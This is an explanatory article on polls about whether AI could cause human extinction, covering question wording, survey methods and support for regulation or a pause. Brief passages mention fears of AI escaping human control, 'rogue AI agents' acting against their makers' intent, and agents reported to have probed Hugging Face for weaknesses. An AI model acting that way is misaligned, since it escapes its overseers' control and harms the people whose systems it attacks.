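# Polls on whether AI could cause human extinction, and what they say about warning the public

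## How many people say AI could end humanity, and how has that changed since 2023?

Polls on whether AI could wipe out humanity began in earnest in the spring of 2023, when two public statements brought the idea from a small research community into the news. Pollsters have asked Americans and Britons about it ever since. The fear is that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control, or help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction, and that nobody will survive. In the American polls below, the share who express this worry in some form ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters.

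The earlier statement was an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and campaigners have since called any such halt a pause. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, but no leading laboratory stopped training such systems.

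Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The March letter had warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, whereas the CAIS statement was an extinction warning, meaning a public message that AI could kill everyone or end the human race.

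### Who answers the polls

Most of the figures below come from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster picks members who together resemble the population, then weights their answers so that people from under-represented groups count for more. YouGov (2026), whose panel supplies the longest American series on AI and extinction, weighted its survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026 by gender, age, race, education, region, party, voter registration and past votes. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 5, so some respondents counted nearly 100 times as much as others.

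For a probability sample, the pollster draws at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so each person has a known chance of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) used a panel of this type. It surveyed 1,330 US adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

YouGov's margin of error that spring was 3.8 points for 1,099 people. Annenberg's margin uses the same arithmetic but deserves more trust because it is based on random selection, although that is weakened by the many people who decline to take part. YouGov's margin holds only if weighting has removed every relevant difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't, and no census records opinions about AI to check that against. Panel members may know AI tools better than neighbours of the same age and schooling,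 but it is unclear whether that makes them more or less frightened.

The bias mostly affects the percentage that a single poll reports. If it stays roughly constant, it cancels out in comparisons of one pollster's results on the same question over time, so YouGov's series is better evidence of change than any two headline results from different firms.

### YouGov's question, 2023 to 2026

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The first survey in the series, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), polled 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023 and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. The total fell to 43% in a survey of 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, and to 36% by December 2024.

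The share of people concerned that AI could end humanity then rose. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in a survey of 1,112 people at the end of June. In the spring 2026 survey, 45% were concerned, 38% were not very or not at all concerned, and 18% were not sure.

How many of these movements are real? The margin on a change between two polls is larger than the margin on either one: it is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so two polls with margins of 4 points each give about 5.7 points on the difference. The fall of 7 points from November 2023 to December 2024 is outside the margin, and so is the rise of 8 points from March 2025 to spring 2026. The jump from 37% to 43% within three months of 2025 only just clears the bar, and rounding could put it back under. The drop of 3 points during 2023 sits right on the line. The step from 43% to 45% is well inside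 it. (These sums assume that the surveys of December 2024 and March 2025 were of YouGov's usual size, about 1,100 people.)

YouGov sampled US adults in 2023 but only adult citizens in its 2025 and 2026 surveys. That difference can't account for much of the change in the results. Non-citizens are fewer than one in ten American adults, so even if their answers differed from those of citizens by 20 points, leaving them out would shift the total by less than 2 points.

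The share of Americans concerned about extinction fell after April 2023 but was back to about the same level in spring 2026, after three years in which AI systems had improved enormously. The share who were *very* concerned hardly changed, at 19%, 18%, 16% and 18% in the four surveys with a published breakdown. Most of the change was between mild concern and the answers below it.

YouGov took its first reading twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, when the press was full of the subject, so the 46% may have been a temporary high. If it was, the dip that followed was partly a return to normal, and the later rise was larger than a comparison with 46% suggests. The CAIS statement came out between the first and second readings. The heads of the leading AI companies signed this extinction warning and newspapers around the world reported it, but six months later public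 concern was no higher than before, and perhaps a little lower. Other things happened in those months, and a short-lived effect could have come and gone between the surveys. Still, these two readings don't support the idea that one prominent warning raises public concern permanently.

Concern about extinction has also moved in step with negative views of AI in general. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expect AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% that June, and it was 46% in spring 2026. Some respondents may be using the extinction question to express a general dislike of AI. Other worries about AI are also far more common. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about a list of fifteen, and 63% of respondents were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. The lowest share on that list was 37%, for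 AI reinforcing social biases, which is about twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

### The headline figures

The figures cited in political argument are usually higher than those from YouGov's own polls. An early and often repeated one comes from a 2023 poll that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US group founded that year that commissions polls and advocates a cautious approach to AI. Of the voters interviewed, 76% said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. When AIPI put the substance of the CAIS statement to voters, 70% agreed.

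In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*. In a mid-September 2026 poll of Americans by Public First for Politico, 17% thought destruction was "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned.

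| Poll | Date | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov | 2023 | US voters | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% say it could |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
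| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The fall and rise in the last column don't show a trend in opinion, because no two rows share a question. A person can believe that AI *could* threaten humanity and still think it unlikely that AI *will* destroy it. Results differ even among polls that use the word "likely". In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, about half of Yahoo's share (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

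The headline figures also depend heavily on which answers are counted. Politico's 63% includes everyone who chose "moderate", and it falls to 37% if only those who saw a significant risk or near-certainty are counted. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned.

Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45%, although both pollsters asked about concern. Part of the gap comes from the answer options. YouGov lets people say they are not sure, and 18% did, while only about 2% gave no answer in Quinnipiac's poll. Excluding the unsure respondents raises YouGov's figure to 55%. Quinnipiac's milder phrase, "could potentially threaten", probably explains some of the remaining gap, and the five months between the surveys may also contribute. The survey method may matter too, since Quinnipiac has traditionally telephoned random numbers,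 which produces a probability sample but means people answer to a live interviewer, while YouGov and Public First conduct their polls online.

The 2.2-point margin of error on Politico's poll assumes a purely random sample of 2,064 people and makes no allowance for weighting. An adjustment like the one YouGov makes would bring it nearer to 3 points. This hardly matters for differences of 20 or 30 points between questions, but it does matter when comparing one month's poll with the next.

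### Liberals and conservatives part ways

In 2023, concern that AI could end humanity differed little by political affiliation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. In AIPI's poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said that AI could threaten human existence.

By September 2026 the share among liberals had risen 19 points to 61%, while the share among conservatives was 44%, a negligible one-point change. Margins of error are larger for subgroups because they contain fewer people. In a survey of 1,100 people in which a quarter call themselves liberal, the margin for liberals alone is between 7 and 8 points, far less than the 19-point rise.

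Other polls from the same month also found more concern among Democrats than Republicans, but the size of the gap varied. In YouGov's weekly survey for The Economist, conducted on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI in general very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The gap was narrower in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The Express Tribune described Trump as dismissing warnings about existential risk, so a clear majority of his voters disagree with him on Politico's wording.

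Trump's stance is one plausible cause of the split. He has made AI development an economic priority, and voters often take their cue on an unfamiliar subject from politicians they like or dislike. But if that fully explained the split, conservatives would probably have become calmer, and they haven't. Liberals have become more worried, which could equally be due to distrust of technology companies or fear for jobs. The polls don't show which explanation is right.

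The partisan split also affects how to read the national figure, which can stay flat even when concern in one party changes a lot. A later rise may come almost entirely from one party. Concern about extinction may be more likely to lead to legislation if 45% of each party shares it than if 61% of only one party does.

### The warnings of September 2026

In 2023 Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 they went further and, along with Musk, publicly called for slower development of advanced AI. The Express Tribune reported this alongside the results of a Politico poll. About half of the Americans in that poll thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. But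 later that month, 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Several polls followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), last updated on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In early October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that finding from a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain in a week that had brought a series of warnings.

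Americans were souring on AI well before the warnings, so the warnings don't seem to explain all of this anxiety. In both March and September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, in the same words, whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, which Quinnipiac called little changed from March. In March, Quinnipiac had already reported that a growing number saw more harm than good in AI.

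That result is evidence against a large shift in overall opinion about AI in September. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since people can come to fear extinction without changing their minds about how chatbots affect their work. YouGov's American headline from the same weeks, that concerns were "rising quickly", suggests the opposite. Both can be right if the warnings, or the events around them, changed how people saw the larger dangers but not their everyday experience of AI.

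Even if extinction concern did jump between the spring and the end of September, the warnings would be only part of the explanation, because AI was also in the news. Quinnipiac introduced its poll by referring to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", programs that carry out tasks on their own and had done things their makers did not intend. On the day The Express Tribune reported Politico's results, it also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. A respondent who told Public First on 14 September that destruction was "almost certain" might have heard Altman, read about the hack, or done neither.

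More polling of the same type would not isolate the effect of the warnings. Incidents give company leaders something to warn about, and warnings prompt reporters to look for incidents, so the two tend to rise and fall together. Concern had also been climbing since early 2025, so some increase by September was likely even without major AI news that month. And the whole country was exposed to the same news at once, so there is no comparison group of otherwise similar Americans who missed the warnings. Researchers have to create one by showing a warning to some people at random and withholding it from the rest.

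## How much do the answers depend on the question?

Between April and July 2023, polls of Americans about extinction from AI produced figures of 4%, 9%, 22%, 46% and 76%. The range comes from differences in the questions, since opinion can't have swung that far in four months. YouGov's 46% and the 76% in AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* come from questions about concern. The three lower figures come from a single survey of 2,444 adults in April 2023, in which Rethink Priorities, a US research organisation, asked about likelihood.

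| Result | Pollster | Answers that count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Rethink Priorities | AI is the single likeliest cause of human extinction |
| 9% | Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years |
| 22% | Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years |
| 46% | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
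| 76% | AIPI | Extremely, very or somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to the human race's existence |

### What "concerned" means

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people can take "how concerned are you" in at least three ways: how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may answer "very concerned" because they think nothing could be worse, while someone who puts it at 30% but never thinks about it may answer "not very concerned". The 46% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

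Another possible flaw in YouGov's first survey, on 3 April 2023, was that the extinction question came after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another, about a pause, that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the question about superhuman intelligence and moved the one about a pause after the extinction question. It also listed eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned (18% very and 28% somewhat).

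So the earlier questions probably hadn't created the result. But YouGov made all its changes at once, so some may have cancelled others out. Removing the mention of profound risks should lower concern, while presenting people with nine ways humanity could end might well raise it.

AI ranked fifth of the nine. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about world war, while 53% were concerned about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. A quarter were concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, which suggests how readily people express concern about anything on such a list. Concern also didn't always match perceived likelihood. While 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely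 and 46% concerned.

Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. That is inconsistent with their later answers. Anyone concerned that AI or another specific cause could end the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending, so the general figure should be at least as high as the 66% for nuclear weapons. Only 17% were unconcerned about all nine causes, so it should actually be at least 83%. At least 40% of respondents therefore expressed no concern about extinction until YouGov suggested how it might happen.

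YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific scenario more likely than a broader one that contains it. A more charitable reading is that people concerned about nuclear war may be thinking of the war itself, which would be terrible even if some of humanity survived, and people concerned about AI may be thinking of lesser harms too. A separate YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is in the middle of the range YouGov has recorded for AI alone, though a question about all technologies ought to produce a higher number.

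### Three wordings of a pause

The April redesign also included a split-sample test, in which a pollster gives randomly chosen groups different wordings of one question. YouGov asked a third of respondents only whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57% said yes. A second group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and 61% supported it. The last group read the same sentence plus critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, and 60% supported the pause.

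YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 330 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is more than 7 points, so the test could only have detected a large effect. Everyone had also just answered questions about nine ways humanity could die out, so one more mention of risk may not have added much. The second wording had drawn 69% in YouGov's survey a week earlier, and the gap between its two results is larger than the gap between different wordings in this test.

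### Deadlines and forced choices

YouGov's question set no deadline, and 44% of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Someone could give that answer while thinking of the year 3000. Rethink Priorities asked about two deadlines, and 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, compared with 9% within 10 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

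The 13-point gap between 9% and 22% reflects the deadline, because the rest of the question stayed the same. The drop from 44% to 22% is harder to explain because Rethink also recruited from a different opt-in panel and offered "only slightly likely" as an answer, which may have attracted people who would have told YouGov "somewhat likely".

The 4% comes from a question in which Rethink asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five specific causes, behind a pandemic at 8%. A respondent who thinks extinction from AI is moderately likely, but extinction from nuclear war more likely, counts towards the 22% but not the 4%. The low figure measures how AI compares with older fears, and it would stay low even if everyone became more worried about every cause.

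Letting people choose more than one cause raises AI's share. When YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three causes, 16% included robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Less than two months earlier, 43% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. So well over half of those who express concern when asked directly about AI would probably leave it out of their top three.

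### When nobody mentions AI

Poll questions that list possible causes of extinction remind people of AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to name the things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change appeared in 58% of responses, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37% and AI in 9%.

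In 2023, about 17% of Britons chose AI from YouGov's list of possible causes. A smaller share named AI when people had three blank spaces to fill in, even though they gave more answers. Climate change rose well above the 38% it got from YouGov's list, probably because nearly everyone filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents ticked about two causes each.

Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations. People may find the idea plausible when someone else raises it but not think of it themselves, or they may think of it and keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Rethink looked for signs of the second in an April 2023 survey, asking Americans to guess what percentage of their fellow citizens thought human extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18%,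 twice the 9% who held the view themselves. Embarrassment could explain the gap, but people may also just be bad at guessing what others think.

More Americans seem to be naming AI as a likely cause of human extinction without being prompted. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a series of surveys, each of about 300 Americans, that asked for three likely causes of extinction. The share naming AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and later 24%. The samples are small, but a rise from 7% to 24% is too big to be chance. YouGov's polls, which ask people directly how concerned they are about AI causing extinction, show no such rise in concern over the same years.

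### Asking for a number

Even when a poll asks for a percentage instead of offering words like "somewhat", different summaries of the answers can give very different figures. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% said there was no chance at all. The median, or middle answer, was 15%, and the mean was 26%.

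A small invented example has almost the same shape. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers), and the mean is 26.3%. A campaigner could correctly report that the average person sees about a one-in-four chance of extinction, and a sceptic could correctly report that the most common answer is 1%. The mean is also sensitive to a few high answers. If the person who answered 90% had said 50%, the mean would fall to 22.3%, while the median and the most common answer would stay the same.

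The way people enter their answer also matters. In March 2023 the pollster Public First asked about extinction from advanced AI in the next hundred years and offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest. The median answer was 1%, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024. AI Impacts also ran a small survey in which some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button marked with a range. The question covered humanity becoming "substantially disempowered" as well as extinct. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that people with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities. One suggested reason is that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

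AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must put the risk much lower than 15%, because people see several other dangers as bigger than AI. If AI had a 15% chance of ending humanity by 2100 and four other causes were each likelier, the total would come to at least 75%, and few people live as though they believed that. But this reasoning assumes that people's answers are consistent with each other, and YouGov's 43% suggests that they aren't. Many respondents may have no number in mind until someone asks for one.

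### Agreeing with every prediction

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the tendency to agree with, or call likely, whatever statement a survey presents. The October 2025 poll by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) may be an example. It listed five predictions about AI and asked how likely each was to come true at some point in the future:

- 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can.
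- 63% thought it likely that AI will become too advanced for humans to control.
- 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.
- 60% thought it likely that AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change.
- 53% thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity.

A majority of respondents agreed with each of the five statements, including two that are hard to reconcile. Since 61% and 53% add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have said both that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence and that it will probably destroy humanity. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% thought AI would probably never surpass us but would probably become so intellectually advanced that we lose control of it.

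The answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they seem inconsistent because the usual story of AI destroying humanity depends on systems that outthink people. AI no smarter than humans could still help a terrorist design a virus or set off a nuclear war. People also use "somewhat likely" loosely, and someone who takes it to mean a one-in-three chance can apply it to two mutually exclusive outcomes.

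Yahoo/YouGov gave respondents no "not sure" option on this question, although 13% had chosen it a moment earlier when asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be positive or negative. Undecided people therefore had to pick a side, and any tendency to agree with the statement would push them towards "likely". A split-sample test could measure how much of the 53% this explains by asking half the respondents to judge the statement that AI will destroy humanity and the other half the statement that it never will. If majorities called both likely, the 53% would be very weak evidence that most people expect AI to destroy humanity.

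AI Impacts found something similar by accident. It showed each respondent one of eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity, including a dummy that only described how AI could help make music. People rated the dummy the third most compelling. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so the exact rank means little, but respondents clearly gave some credit to an argument that contained no threat.

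### Polls that campaigners pay for

Critics say that polls commissioned by advocacy groups lead respondents to the answer the client wants. AIPI says openly that it exists to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

AIPI's 76% depends a good deal on the answer options. AIPI presented it as the share of voters who "believe" AI could threaten humanity, but respondents had rated how concerned they were. AI Impacts lists the answers: 24% extremely concerned, 19% very, 33% somewhat and 18% not at all. The headline figure combines the first three. YouGov's own scale has two concerned and two unconcerned answers, so a mildly uneasy person can choose "not very concerned", while the same person in AIPI's poll had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". AIPI's claim that 86% believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe was constructed the same way, and elsewhere in its press release the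 figure is 83%.

Other AIPI questions paired a benefit with a severe harm. In AIPI's spring 2024 poll, *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, 63% of voters wanted nobody ever to develop a system that could create beautiful art but also child pornography. For a system that could help people live longer but also help create biological weapons, 33% said never and 60% chose slow, regulated development. The pairing is fair in that real systems do have both kinds of use, but AIPI's headline, that the potential benefits don't make up for the risks, depends heavily on which harm it paired with which benefit.

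Polls on California's SB 1047 allow a more direct comparison, because opposing camps surveyed the state within three months of each other in 2024. The bill would have placed safety requirements on companies developing the largest AI models. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, gave arguments from both sides, and found 59% in support and 20% opposed. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) called this "overwhelming support". In August, the polling firm Bold Decision told voters that small startups could face enormous fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and that investment and jobs might leave the state, but gave no argument in favour of the bill. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024).

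AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, answered the group's critics by writing its next poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Their description of the bill put the case against it first, the reverse of AIPI's order in July. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. That is close to AIPI's earlier result, so its own wording doesn't seem to have inflated support for this bill. But even with wording both men had agreed on, support varied between questions. It fell to 54% when voters weighed a longer set of arguments, and to 48%, with 33% opposed, when they learned which politicians, newspapers and scientists were on each side.

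The dispute has since spread to other pollsters. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that champions technological innovation, criticizes a Blue Rose Research survey whose stated purpose included finding which messages about AI increase support for Democrats. ITIF accepts that the public's anxieties are real, but objects that respondents had to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. It also objects that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried a near-even split of 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's future. The first objection is sound, and applies equally to AIPI's pairing of art with child pornography. The second is weaker, because a person can be optimistic about AI in general and still fear superintelligent AI.

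Those anxieties persist when questions are worded neutrally. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes an effort to phrase every question neutrally, although the Institute had campaigned against blocking state AI laws. Most respondents still supported regulation, and several complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI.

Other polls from 2023, most of which AI Impacts lists, support some of AIPI's findings from that year but not others. A Monmouth University telephone poll found 55% worried about an existential threat, and YouGov found 46%, compared with AIPI's 76%. Other polls did find majority agreement with the CAIS statement. Majorities also supported a federal agency to regulate AI in AIPI's poll (56%), Monmouth's (55%) and Rethink's (70%), although opposition ranged from 14% to 41%. AIPI also found that 72% wanted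 to slow AI down and 12% to speed it up. When Public First offered a third choice, carrying on at around the same pace, 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to go slower and 11% faster.

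## What do people want done, and how much does it matter to them?

People who worry about AI may want at least four policies. Regulation lets companies keep building more powerful systems as long as they follow rules. A slowdown makes them build those systems more slowly. A pause stops them for a fixed period or until someone shows that the systems are safe, and a ban stops them permanently. In American polls from 2025 and 2026, regulation is much more popular than every alternative that pollsters have offered. Support for a pause ranges from 21% to 67%, and much of that variation comes from which other options the polls included.

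### Regulation

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll from May, in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

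Regulation is easy to support when people are asked about it on its own, as they were in these polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a harder test, in which 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels chose between pairs of policies on 10–11 June 2026. One policy was mandatory standards that would require companies to stop their most advanced models from helping people make bioweapons or from evading human control. Voters preferred these standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

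The option of no regulation was easy to reject because AIPI described it as leaving users with all the responsibility for illegal activity. When the alternatives were more moderate, respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and standards led by the government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%. Regulation's lead fell from 70 points to about 40, which is still very large for a question of economic policy.

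That autumn, Trump announced that several major developers had voluntarily agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements set no penalty for breaking them. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reported this alongside a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October. In that poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. Among all voters, 57%, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% said much the same about Congress.

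A majority for "stricter regulation" can include people who want very different laws. One voter may want protection from layoffs, another fewer data centres, and a third government inspectors who test new models for dangerous abilities. Americans also disagree about who should be in charge. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more.

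### Slowing down

In AIPI's first poll, in 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. Since then pollsters have more often asked whether AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% of US adults said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). AP-NORC asked a probability sample of 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September. Labow reports that 64% said too quickly, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter were satisfied with the pace.

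The two results are almost identical, although company leaders issued their warnings between the two polls. The share of people who think AI is moving too fast may even have fallen slightly. Pew's figure rises to 75% if its undecided respondents are left out, and hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was undecided. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so this isn't good evidence of a decline, but there is also no sign here that the warnings convinced more people.

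Polls from opt-in panels and news organisations vary more. TechRadar reported 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast.

A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to intervene, as many people do about social change in general. Questions about slowing AI down come closer to measuring whether people want action. More than half of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). In the same month, CBS News summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

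Democrats are keener than Republicans to slow AI down. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The evidence on age is less clear. Fortune reported from the AP-NORC data that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. AIPI found the reverse in June, with 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. AIPI asked about AI as a whole and AP-NORC about its speed, so young people may like AI but want it to arrive more slowly. Or the young people who join survey panels may be unusually fond of technology.

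### A pause, and what people can choose instead

Early polls found more support than opposition for a pause in AI development. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% of Americans in favour and 25% against. YouGov found about 60% in favour of a six-month pause that month, with little difference between the three wordings it tested.

More recent questions usually tie the pause to a condition. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight told 1,509 adults in July and August 2025 that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate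 pause until safety is proven.

Support for a pause was lower when people had to choose between pausing and continuing to build powerful AI for its potential benefits. In the Politico poll of September 2026, which offered this choice, 48% said AI had become so advanced that development should pause (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

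The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options that month. 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose slowing it down.

The "ban" in AIPI's forced-choice questions was also a pause, since it would have applied only until research proved the more powerful systems safe. The table compares it with the other polls.

| Poll | Date | What people could choose instead | Share choosing a halt |
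|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Oppose it, or say "not sure" | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | Oppose it, or take no side | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | Continue building for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |
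| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Support for a pause falls as the alternative offered in the poll becomes more attractive to people worried about AI. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but would be satisfied with strict rules would support a pause in the first poll and reject it in the last without changing their mind.

A middle option could explain how the same public gave 30% support for stopping in Quinnipiac's poll and 48% in Politico's in the same month. Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as a choice, and 47% picked it. If it had left that option out and 18 of those 47 points had gone to stopping, support for stopping would also have been 48%. This is only an illustration, because the two polls used different wordings and samples.

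Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered, so neither figure is its true level. If Congress were choosing between a pause and doing nothing, the higher results would be the better guide. But Congress could also pass safety standards, and when AIPI offered voters that option, two-thirds chose it. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, which AIPI interprets more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

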